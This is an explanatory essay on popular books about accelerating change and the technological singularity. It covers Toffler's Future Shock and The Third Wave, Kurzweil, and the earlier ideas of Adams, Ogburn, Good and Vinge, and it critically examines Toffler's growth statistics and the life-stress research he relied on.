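# Alvin Toffler, Ray Kurzweil and popular books on accelerating change and the technological singularity

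## The authors, the genre and the idea of accelerating change

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological or social change rises over time. From 1970 on, bestsellers brought this claim to general readers. The best known are Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) and *The Third Wave* (1980), and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Some of the authors also forecast a technological singularity, a point at which change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human life.

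Books of this kind extend a handful of trends by some decades and describe the life that would result. Their writers are journalists or inventors, not academic specialists in the fields they draw on. Newsweek, in a notice that the publisher printed in the paperback of Toffler's book, compared it to David Riesman's *The Lonely Crowd* and John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society*, which had shaped how Americans saw the 1950s. But Riesman and Galbraith were professors writing mainly about a society that already existed, while Toffler was a reporter writing about one that was still arriving. The Los Angeles Times obituary, *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87*, records two common reactions to his books. Some readers took them as survival manuals for the future, and some critics called them "glossily packaged over-simplifications."

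### The authors

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) grew up in Brooklyn, the son of Polish Jewish immigrants. After New York University he worked for five years as a welder in the Midwest to study assembly lines and mass production firsthand. He next covered labor for newspapers, then wrote about business. He began *Future Shock* in the 1960s and later in life also advised companies and governments.

Heidi Toffler (1929–2019), born Adelaide Elizabeth Farrell, gave up graduate study in linguistics and married Alvin in 1950. Like him, she took factory work, and she became a union shop steward in an aluminum foundry. *Future Shock* appeared under Alvin's name alone, but Myers (2023), in *Future Shock Explores the Impact of Change*, credits the book to both of them and lists Heidi as an editor and writer.

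Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, was an engineer before he became a forecaster. He was the principal developer of the first "omni-font" character recognition software, which reads printed letters in any typeface. He used it in a machine that reads books aloud to blind people, later made music synthesizers, and founded companies to sell his inventions. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* he summarized his theory of history, which holds that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution, including technology, supplies the tools for the next.

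### Five growth curves

Arguments about acceleration often turn on the shape of a curve, and people use the word "exponential" loosely for several different shapes.

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. At 7 percent a year, for example, a quantity doubles about every ten years. In double exponential growth, the percentage grows exponentially and doubling times shrink. In hyperbolic growth, which is more extreme still, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

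The table shows one example of each kind of growth. The linear column adds one at every step, and the exponential column doubles. The double exponential column squares the previous number. The hyperbolic column is six divided by the number of steps left before step 6. The S-curve doubles at first but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
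|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 65,536 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 6 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 18 quintillion | infinite | 60.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | a 309-digit number | none | 506 |

Kurzweil's favorite lesson concerns the first two columns. In a transcript at the Computer History Museum (2013), he points out that thirty linear steps reach 30, while thirty doublings (2, 4, 8, 16...) reach a billion (exactly 1,073,741,824). Business Insider's *Google's genius futurist has one theory* repeats a version in which Kurzweil starts counting from one, which makes the thirtieth number only about 537 million. The slip illustrates his point, since the last doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Kurzweil thinks people misjudge the future because they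 picture it in linear terms. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he says that when someone tells him a technology is a hundred years off, he replies that it may be a hundred years away at today's rate of progress, "which will take 25 years."

Only the hyperbolic column has a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the word refers to a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. The hyperbolic column trails even the linear one until step 5 and has no value from step 6 on. Exponential and double exponential curves, by contrast, have a finite value at every date. An exponential curve also has no bend where the steep part begins, because any apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. Anyone who argues from exponential growth to a singularity therefore needs a further premise about what happens when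 the quantity reaches a particular level.

The S-curve causes a different difficulty, because at first it looks almost the same as an exponential. At step 5 it stands at 31.0 and the exponential at 32, a gap of 3 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By step 10 the exponential is twice as high. Growth along an S-curve equals exponential growth multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused, and early on that fraction is close to one. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to a million therefore barely changes the first five rows. The early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. A forecaster has to get that information from physics, from the size of a market, or from a reason to expect that a new technology will take over when the old one runs out.

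### The idea before 1970

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure acceleration more than sixty years before Toffler, in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of the memoir that he circulated privately in 1907. By his rough reckoning, the useful power that the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same ratio to ocean steamers, halving 30,000 horsepower in 1905 once a decade to reach 234 horsepower for 1835, which he judged accurate enough. He had no statistics for the centuries before 1800, and he readily admitted that he extended the law back past Newton and Gutenberg by assuming a doubling time, perhaps fifty years, perhaps twenty-five. Adams also saw that the growth might slow. If the human mind behaved like a vegetable, he wrote, it would reach its limits of growth. If it did not, it would soon "need to jump."

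In a 1909 essay reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams put a date on the jump. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before it. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring human thought to its limit in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, the limit would fall around 2025. The final phase is nearly the same length in both versions, and the date of the limit depends almost entirely on when one decides that the mechanical phase ended, which the square-root rule does little to settle.

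The sociologist William Ogburn supplied the mechanism that Adams lacked. Most inventions combine older ones. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that a larger stock of elements makes more new combinations possible, so inventions tend to pile up exponentially. Ten elements make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. (If every pair were equally fruitful, growth would be hyperbolic rather than exponential.) Writing in the 1920s, Ogburn compared the process with compound interest, but he expected real growth to come in jumps after fundamental inventions such as steam power, and he warned that a formula fitted to the past might fail outside it.

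Ogburn is better known for "cultural lag," the idea that laws, customs and institutions adapt more slowly than the material conditions around them. In his example, American settlers had good reason to clear forests for farmland, but people kept clearing them after trees were no longer abundant. Ogburn estimated that conservation came at least a quarter of a century late. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Future Shock*, Toffler built on this theory. Toffler attributed the strain to the speed of change itself, whereas Ogburn had attributed it to the gap between the fast and slow parts of society.

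The word "singularity" entered discussions of accelerating change through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary memoir of his friend, who had helped to found modern computing, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. This single sentence, Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, is thin evidence for any theory of von Neumann's, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle toward any value, even infinity, but Ulam does not indicate whether either man meant the term so strictly.

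The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Unlike the arguments of Adams and Ogburn, his does not depend on a historical trend. It leaves open whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

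### Vinge's essay and the three meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined these ideas. He first used the word "singularity" in print in a 1983 magazine column, but later writers quote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In it, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and, more specifically, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: computers that "wake up," large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

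Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded." Minds greater than ours would drive progress from then on, and people could no more foresee the result than animals can foresee human history. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, acceleration would yield only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, which is close to the outcome that worried Toffler.

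Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than most researchers supposed, engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Hardware performance would then follow an S-curve and start to level off in the early 2000s. People would have powerful machines and a golden age, but progress would end. Vinge acknowledged that the data available in 1993 could not rule this out.

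By 2007 the word had come to cover so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, tried to sort out its uses. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim":

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which allow fairly precise dates for inventions such as artificial intelligence.
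- **The event horizon.** This is Vinge's sense. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and the strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **The intelligence explosion.** This is Good's sense, in which smarter minds use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. On the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away until it meets physical limits.

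A simple sum shows why the threshold in the last strong claim is one. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, one initial improvement leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the total grows without limit. Later writers have divided the loop into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production separately, because training a new AI model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

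Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast contradicts the event horizon claim that nobody can predict anything after that arrival. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, since minds that run at the speed of transistors should improve chips much faster than human engineers did.

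Each of the core claims can also be true without the others. Technology could speed up for centuries without producing a mind greater than a human one, and a society whose rate of invention was flat could discover by chance how to build a machine that improves itself. Even a single superhuman mind that never improved would make some of the future impossible for humans to predict, though perhaps less of it than Vinge supposed. For example, a weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict with some confidence who will win.

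Evidence for one meaning therefore does not carry over to another. A chart of falling computer prices is relevant to accelerating change but is only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil, and Toffler with a question mark, as advocates of accelerating change. The question mark is reasonable. Toffler was sure that change was speeding up, but he wrote about how that affects people, and he did not need a curve smooth enough to predict when an invention would arrive.

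## Future Shock (1970)

In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued that people can absorb only so much change in a given time. He believed that the rich industrial countries were nearing this limit and that many of their citizens were already suffering from a new illness, which he called future shock. He had introduced the term in a 1965 article for the magazine *Horizon* to describe the "shattering stress and disorientation" that follow too much change in too short a time.

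The phrase "future shock" may be older than the article. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* points out that Neil Postman and Charles Weingartner used it in a 1963 talk to educators to mean a "social paralysis" that rapid technological change causes. But Toffler told *New Scientist* in a 1994 interview that "we" had coined it by analogy with culture shock.

### The argument

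Travelers suffer culture shock when familiar cues stop working, for example in a country where a supposedly fixed price is negotiable and laughter may mean anger. Future shock is the same experience at home, caused by changes in one's own culture. Toffler thought it was much worse, because its victims can't return to the culture they knew, as a Peace Corps volunteer can.

To convey how abrupt the change had been, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of these lifetimes in caves. They had writing for only the last seventy, printed words in any quantity for the last six, and electric motors for the last two. Most of the goods they used in 1970 dated from the 800th. During that same lifetime, farming had lost its dominance in one country after another, and by about 1956 white-collar workers outnumbered blue-collar workers in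 the United States. Toffler called the society that was now arriving "super-industrialism." (Ten years later he would call it the Third Wave.)

Toffler described technology as the engine of this acceleration and knowledge as its fuel. Innovation runs in a loop in which someone has an idea, someone else puts it to use, and its spread gives other people new ideas. People can also combine each new machine with all the existing ones, as Ogburn had argued in the 1920s. Toffler added that every stage of the loop was getting shorter.

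To explain how social change affects individuals, Toffler pictured a life as a channel through which "situations" flow, each involving things, places, people, organizations and ideas. When society changes faster, situations get shorter, so more of them pass through the channel in a year. Toffler used the word *transience* for the rate at which a person's ties to these five elements turn over. *Novelty* rises when fewer situations resemble earlier ones, so that experience is less of a guide. *Diversity* is the range of options, which can grow into "overchoice." The three are worse in combination than alone because transience forces people to decide quickly, while novelty and diversity give them decisions that take a long time.

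Toffler held that people function well only within an "adaptive range" of stimulation, growing dull below it and breaking down above it. Part of his evidence came from experiments on information processing, which he illustrated with an imaginary factory worker who must press a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. The worker's mind wanders if the belt is too slow, and he makes mistakes and gets angry if it is too fast. If he has to watch for a sequence of colors and choose among several buttons, he fails at a lower belt speed. Psychologists measure the information in such tasks in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit, so a choice among eight buttons takes three.

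These experiments show that performance has a limit when someone else sets the pace. Outside the laboratory, people set much of the pace themselves. Toffler gives many examples of people doing this, such as closing doors, putting off decisions, rereading detective stories and taking the usual route home. The book helped to popularize the term "information overload." Whether overload is a disease or a nuisance depends on how much information people can refuse. Toffler thought they could refuse less and less, but he offered no measurements.

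Toffler also drew evidence from extreme situations. A British soldier behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep while machine-gun bullets hit the ground around him. During a tornado in Waco, Texas, a girl climbed through the broken window of a music store, calmly bought a record and left. Toffler saw a common pattern in soldiers, disaster victims and travelers with culture shock, who become confused, then irritable, and finally apathetic. He saw the same apathy in young Americans living in caves on a beach in Crete. But soldiers and tornado victims are in danger of death, and soldiers often go without sleep. Danger or lack of sleep could produce the symptoms without novelty. Culture shock is the only one of his three comparisons that involves unfamiliarity without danger, and it is also the mildest.

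Toffler sorted the victims of future shock into four types. The Denier insists that nothing important has changed, the Specialist keeps up with change only in one narrow field, the Reversionist clings to old routines, and the Super-Simplifier seizes on a single idea to explain everything. The Denier makes the theory hard to test, because doubting that change is speeding up counts as a symptom. The introduction has a similar problem, since Toffler admits that some of his facts are probably out of date and counts this as support for his thesis.

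Toffler also wrote in the introduction that serious futurists do not make predictions. He asked readers to supply a "probably" or an "in my opinion" wherever he used the word "will," since including the qualifications himself would have buried them in maybes. He added that a theory did not have to be right to be useful, because explorers had needed the inaccurate maps of medieval cartographers to find the New World. This is a fair defense of speculation, but it is weaker for a book whose central claim is medical, and Toffler had just described future shock as "a real sickness."

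### The remedies

Toffler wanted people to regulate change, beginning with their own lives, rather than stop it. He called a moratorium "moral lunacy," because some social reforms were long overdue and most of humanity was still poor.

Toffler's best-known advice is to keep "stability zones." One man he knew had gone through several love affairs, a divorce and a remarriage in a short time, but had held the same job for ten years and drove a battered seven-year-old car. Toffler thought people like him coped with change by keeping part of their lives the same. He suggested that readers estimate how much time and emotion they gave to work, marriage, children and parents, project the figures five or ten years ahead, and avoid big decisions in years that already looked turbulent. He also took up a psychologist's proposal for temporary groups of people facing the same transition, such as divorce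 or retirement.

Toffler proposed a technology ombudsman, a public agency that would investigate complaints about irresponsible uses of technology, publicize them and sue if necessary. Other bodies would screen major inventions before they spread, assessing their physical side effects, their effects on values and whether they were likely to speed up further change. In some cases these bodies could seek an injunction to delay an invention. Toffler also supported Congressman Emilio Daddario's plan for a federal technology assessment board. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but gave it only the power to advise and stopped funding it in 1995.

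Toffler's most ambitious proposal was "anticipatory democracy." He wanted every country, city and neighborhood to hold "social future assemblies," in which ordinary citizens would serve for a few days or weeks, as they do on juries, and discuss what kind of world they wanted in ten, twenty or thirty years. Experts would estimate costs, and legislators would receive the results as advice. He thought television could bring in far more people. In a televised game in 1969 about an imaginary war in the Congo, 50,000 high school students in three cities had advised the players by telephone. Besides the moral argument for participation, he made a practical one, that goals imposed from above would increasingly fail because a small group with no say can disrupt the whole of a tightly connected society.

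### Toffler's growth figures

The book's argument depends on the claim that change was accelerating. Toffler conceded that there is no absolute way to measure change, then gave a long series of statistics as evidence. His arithmetic is mostly sound, but the statistics prove less than he thought.

Toffler reported that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5 percent a year and would double within eleven years. His arithmetic was right, but the rate was far too high. The United Nations estimates that the urban population rose from about 1.35 billion in 1970 to 1.75 billion in 1980, or 2.6 percent a year, and did not double until the late 1990s.

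By Toffler's count, the world had four cities with at least a million people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. Their number grew by 3.2 percent a year in the first period and 3.4 percent in the second. The growth was therefore very nearly exponential, with a doubling time that hardly changed, even though the totals look explosive.

Toffler shows the same confusion in using one of his most striking quotations. The economist Kenneth Boulding, born in 1910, observed that by many statistical measures half of human history lay within living memory. Anything that grows exponentially has this property at every date, as with Kurzweil's thirty doublings, but Toffler took it as a sign that the present was unique. A Victorian could have made a similar remark about coal, and Henry Adams came close to making it.

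Toffler did claim that the percentage rate of economic growth was itself rising. Between 1960 and 1968, the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development grew by 4.5 to 5 percent a year, which doubles output about every fifteen years. He concluded that output would double perhaps five times in a seventy-year life, reaching thirty-two times its starting level. At that rate, output would double only 4.7 times in seventy years, about a twenty-five-fold increase. Toffler could have replied that he expected doubling times to shrink, which would make up the difference.

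After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed across the industrial world, so economies took longer to double in size. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Western Europe's output grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.1 percent from 1973 to 1998. Japan's rate fell from 9.3 to 3.0 percent, and the United States' rate fell from 3.9 to 3.0 percent. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes about eight times as large in seventy years.

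The slowdown makes Toffler's evidence from France look worse. He noted that French industrial production rose by only 5 percent between 1910 and 1939, but by about 220 percent between 1948 and 1965. This comparison mainly shows that industry does better in peace than in war. The first period includes the First World War, fought partly in France's industrial north, and the Depression. The second begins three years after the Second World War ended, when factories could grow quickly by rebuilding what they had lost.

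Toffler also cites evidence on the speed of innovation. A researcher at the Stanford Research Institute had found that electrical appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, took an average of thirty-four years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight. But the early appliances could not sell widely until more houses had electricity. And by the 1960s, no appliance introduced in the 1950s could have taken thirty-four years to peak, so the later group could include only those that peaked quickly.

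Toffler also traced the speed of travel from the camel caravan, at eight miles an hour, to the space capsule, at 18,000. He wrote that on a graph, the line for the past generation "would leap vertically off the page." Apollo 10 had carried its crew at nearly 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, a year before the book came out, and no one has gone much faster since. Airline passengers fly no faster now than they did then. The record looks like an S-curve that was already leveling off when Toffler wrote.

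### The research on life change and illness

The medical argument, in chapter 15, rests mainly on the work of Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe at the University of Washington. They had devised a scale to measure how much change a person has been through, and Toffler called it a breakthrough.

According to Johnson and Sarason's *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress* (1978), Holmes and Rahe listed 42 events and asked people to rate how much readjustment each one requires compared with marriage, which was fixed at 500. They averaged the ratings and divided by ten, so marriage counts for 50 points, the death of a spouse for 100, pregnancy for 40 and a minor violation of the law for 11. A person's score is the sum of the points for events in a recent period. By the values Toffler gives, moving house adds 20 points and a vacation 13, so somebody who married, moved and took a vacation in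 the same year would score 83.

One study in the chapter tested whether such scores could predict illness. In 1967, Rahe and his Navy colleague Ransom Arthur gave questionnaires to some 3,000 sailors on three cruisers in San Diego that were about to spend six months at sea. The questionnaires asked about changes in the sailors' lives over the previous year, but not whether those changes had been good or bad. Near the end of the voyage, the researchers went through the ships' medical records. The 10 percent of men with the most life change had been ill one and a half to two times as much as the 10 percent with the least.

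Toffler did not report the correlation between life change and illness, which was weak. Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)*, which puts the sample at 2,500 sailors, gives it as +0.0118. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.118, since the smaller number would be indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. But even a correlation of 0.118 means that differences in life change account for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in illness. This is compatible with the comparison of the extremes, which shows a small average difference, because most of the variation in illness occurs among men with similar scores.

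Other studies found somewhat stronger links. Rahe followed 88 physicians for nine months. Of the 41 with high scores, 24 reported a change in their health, compared with 8 of the 32 with middle scores and about one in eleven with low scores. In their review of the field, Johnson and Sarason put the usual correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, which leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained.

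It is also uncertain whether stressful events lead to illness or illness leads to more reported events. Depressed people may remember more bad events than others, or bring more of them about. One critic judged that as many as 29 of the 42 items, including changes in sleeping habits and trouble with the boss, could be symptoms or results of illness. Johnson and Sarason take this seriously but note that a link remains when researchers count only events outside a person's control. The evidence for the point values is weaker than the evidence for the link. In *Psychophysical Scaling of Stressful Life Events*, a test on 115 college students, the Holmes and Rahe values did not predict physical symptoms significantly better than a simple count of events.

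The most serious objection to Toffler's theory is that good and bad changes seem to have different effects. He had written that change goes with illness whether or not people see it as undesirable, and his theory is about the speed of change rather than its content. In 1975 Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer scored good and bad events separately. Bad events were correlated with depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies, while good events showed no consistent relation to any of them. These are psychological measures, so the result does not settle the matter for physical disease. But it suggests that the scale measures misfortune, which was already known to harm people, more than it measures change.

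Rahe and Arthur (1976), in *Life Change and Illness Studies*, defended the research but moved away from the simple version Toffler had popularized. They wrote that results were generally positive for conditions as different as diabetes, heart attacks and traffic accidents. But they called early explanations "simplistic" and noted that about 30 percent of people with very high scores in the first studies had stayed well the following year. They thought that upbringing, friends and psychological defenses filter the effect of events. If so, people do not have a fixed capacity for change that a faster society is bound to exceed.

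This research also falls short of supporting Toffler's conclusion because the studies compare people who lived in the same society at the same time. They do not show that the average American had a higher score in 1970 than in 1900, and some of the events that add the most to the score, such as a death in the family, were probably more common in 1900.

### Reception

Random House published *Future Shock* in July 1970 and had printed it fifteen times by the following April. Parts of it had appeared in *Horizon*, *Redbook* and *Playboy*. Estimates of its total sales range from 6 million to 15 million copies.

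Kirkus Reviews (1970) called *Future Shock* a "significant compendium" and consistently interesting, but "original for its breadth rather than its depth." The reviewer noticed some "sure-fire scare topics," such as cyborgs and rented friends, but wrote that Toffler mostly found his shocks in changes that had already begun. Others objected to the style. Richard Lingeman of The New York Times compared the book's facts and speculations to birds whirling past in a tornado, and *Time*'s reviewer complained that overheated prose inflated kernels of truth into generalities. The paperback carried praise from the novelist C. P. Snow and the automation expert John Diebold, both of whom Toffler quotes in the text as authorities on the speed of change.

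### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote a sharp early reply to Toffler in July 1971. McCarthy liked technology even more than Toffler did. His short essay, also titled *Future Shock*, begins with the joke that the world is changing faster "than some people think other people can adapt to."

McCarthy separates the progress of technology from changes in the way people live. Nuclear power was a great technical advance, but when he pressed the light switch, it made no difference to him whether the electricity came from uranium or coal. By this standard, the great upheaval was long past. Between 1890 and 1930, large numbers of people acquired electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, movies and radio. Middle-class families learned to manage without servants and moved to the suburbs. Couples could go out by car,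 and anybody could immediately talk to relatives and business associates.

McCarthy thought that recent inventions had changed society much less than earlier ones. Mass air travel had changed it less than railroads had almost a century earlier, and television had only strengthened the effect of radio. Even the contraceptive pill was a smaller step than it seemed, because many middle-class women had been using reliable contraception since the 1920s.

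McCarthy did not deny that people were under stress, but he thought an important source of it was the rapid social, political and ideological change of the previous five years or so. He thought people who mistook the cause would try to slow technology down when they needed to adapt to the social changes. He expected technology to start transforming daily life again in another five to ten years. In a paper given in 1970, he discussed one way this could happen, by putting an information terminal with a keyboard and a screen in every home (McCarthy, 1972).

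A longer version of the essay, *We Have Fewer Inventions to Get Used To* (1986), adds indoor plumbing to the list and remarks that indoor toilets have had more social impact than the laser. McCarthy explains that he leaves out some of the largest improvements in human life because people easily get used to prosperity and regard health as normal. His mother considered the survival of both her sons a great success, whereas he took his own children's survival for granted. By 1986 the five to ten years of the forecast had passed, and McCarthy wrote only that a new period of rapid change might come "if and when" the right inventions appeared. Home computers were already on sale, but they did not change most people's daily lives until the internet spread in the 1990s.

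The economist Robert Gordon later made a similar case with statistics in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), arguing that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed American life in ways that can happen only once. In 1870 households carried their own water and fuel. By 1940 most city homes had electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and a sewer connection, and someone from 1940 would find a modern kitchen familiar. Since 1970, progress has come mainly in entertainment, communication and information. Gordon's main measure is total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain. It rose by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by about a third of that from 1970 to 2014.

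Toffler could fairly have replied that his theory covers change of every kind, so people could still have been suffering from future shock even if the stress of the 1960s had social causes. He had also argued that technology helps to cause social change, and the pill is a better example than McCarthy allowed. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later found that access to it helped many more young women to train as lawyers and doctors. Against Gordon, he could have said that productivity measures how much better off people are, not how much they have to adapt. Patients do not have to adapt to an antibiotic that saves their lives, while office workers may have to adapt a great deal to a new computer system that produces very little.

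It is harder to see how Toffler could explain the earlier period. McCarthy and Gordon describe a generation that took in electric light, the car, the telephone and radio within about forty years. Slaughter (2001) writes that the revolutions and upheavals of the early twentieth century had already overturned many people's sense of a settled order. If people have a limited capacity for change, that generation should have reached it first. Toffler asserted that no earlier generation had faced such a test, but his figures on output, cities and the speed of travel do not measure how much anyone had to adapt. McCarthy's list of inventions is rough, but it is better evidence on this point.

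### How the forecasts turned out

Toffler seldom gave dates for his forecasts, and he presented many of them as possibilities or as other people's plans. An overall accuracy score would therefore mean little, but some of the forecasts are clear enough to compare with what happened.

| What Toffler expected or thought possible | What happened |
|---|---|
| OLIVER, a personal computer program that would answer questions, remember birthdays, pay bills and eventually make decisions for its owner | Largely right, though it took decades |
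| Meetings of people in different countries over a communications network | Right |
| Temporary groups for people going through the same change in life | Right: support groups are now common |
| Paper dresses cheaper to replace than to clean | Wrong about paper, which was a passing fad, but many people do now treat cheap clothes as disposable |
| Damage to the oceans, and perhaps melting polar ice, from waste heat | Right that the ice would melt, wrong about the main cause, which is greenhouse gases |
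| Cities using up oxygen faster than nature replaces it | Wrong |
| The ability to settle people on other planets "soon" | Wrong |

Toffler's central forecast was that transience would keep rising, but Americans have become much less likely to move to a new home. He wrote that more than 100,000 of them changed their residence on any given day, which comes to about 18 percent of the population a year. In the early 2020s the figure was about 8 percent, according to the US Census Bureau's annual survey.

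Later writers disagree about whether Toffler was right overall. In 2016, shortly after his death, a newspaper writer concluded that his diagnosis "has largely panned out" (a copy of the article survives at News Sniffer). The writer pointed to terrorist bombings, Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the crash of a self-driving Tesla, but admitted that it would be "facile" to blame future shock for any one of them. Such a list is weak evidence, since Toffler could compile an equally alarming one in 1970. Gioia maintains that the exact opposite of future shock happened.

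## The Third Wave and its readers in politics and business

In *Future Shock*, Toffler wrote about the speed of change and said much less about where it was leading. He took up that question ten years later in *The Third Wave* (Toffler, 1980), arguing that a civilization based on information was replacing industrial civilization, much as industry had once replaced farming. *Future Shock* sold better in the West, but *The Third Wave* had more powerful readers, including Zhao Ziyang, the premier of China, and Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in 1995.

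### The three waves

A wave, in Toffler's sense, starts with a new way of producing things, then spreads from place to place and changes the rest of society. The First Wave began about ten thousand years ago with agriculture, and the Second about three hundred years ago with industry. In *Creating a New Civilization* (1995), a C-SPAN interview with both Tofflers, Heidi dated the start of the Third to about 1955. Waves can overlap, so a single country may have subsistence farmers, steelworkers and programmers. The Tofflers expected such a country's worst political conflicts to occur where the waves collide.

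| | First Wave (farming) | Second Wave (industry) | Third Wave (information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | On the land and at home, following daylight and the seasons | In factories and offices, by the clock, with interchangeable workers | Often at home and at flexible hours, with workers valued for what they know |
| Family | A household that produces together | A nuclear family living on wages earned elsewhere | Many kinds, including single parents, childless couples and gay couples |
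| Firm | The household itself, producing mainly for its own use | A large hierarchy producing for the market | A flatter organization built around project teams |
| State | Monarchs and local nobles | A centralized nation-state | Power moves down to regions and up to international bodies |

Toffler thought the Second Wave had separated producing from consuming. A peasant family ate most of what it grew, while a factory worker makes things for strangers and buys what strangers have made. Industrial societies therefore depend on markets and have to coordinate very large numbers of people who never meet.

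According to Toffler, industrial societies follow six principles, whether they are capitalist or communist. A car factory shows all six. It makes identical parts (standardization) and gives each worker one task (specialization), so everybody has to start at the same time (synchronization). It gathers workers, machines and energy in one place (concentration). Its managers assume that bigger is better (maximization), and headquarters makes the decisions (centralization). Toffler saw the same principles in schools, hospitals, prisons and governments.

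Toffler called the reversal of this pattern "de-massification." In manufacturing, it depends on the cost of switching from one product to another. Suppose it costs $10,000 to set up a machine for a new shirt design and $5 to make each shirt. A run of 100,000 shirts then costs $5.10 a shirt, and a run of 100 costs $105 a shirt. If a computer-controlled machine cuts the setup cost to $50, the short run costs $5.50 a shirt, and a small maker can compete with a large one. Toffler expected similar changes in media and politics. Cable channels and specialized magazines would take audiences from the national networks, and shifting coalitions of minorities would replace stable majorities.

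Toffler also coined two terms for life at home. A "prosumer" produces things for personal use instead of for sale, as peasants did. Toffler's examples ranged from do-it-yourself repairs to self-help groups. The "electronic cottage" is a home with a computer and a communications link, where people do work that used to require an office. He hoped electronic cottages would reduce commuting and bring families closer together. He thought teenagers might benefit from joining in the work, and that there might soon be political campaigns in favor of child labor.

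### From anecdotes to a scheme of history

The journalist John Judis, who reassessed the Tofflers' work for *The New Republic* in October 1995, noticed that Toffler's method had changed between books. *Future Shock* moved from anecdotes to observations and then to an explanation, while *The Third Wave* set out a theory of history and deduced the details of the future from it. Judis traced the later method to Marx. The Tofflers had gone to work in Ohio factories as young Marxists. They gave up on revolution when they saw workers getting richer, but they continued to think of history as a series of stages, each growing out of a new way of producing things.

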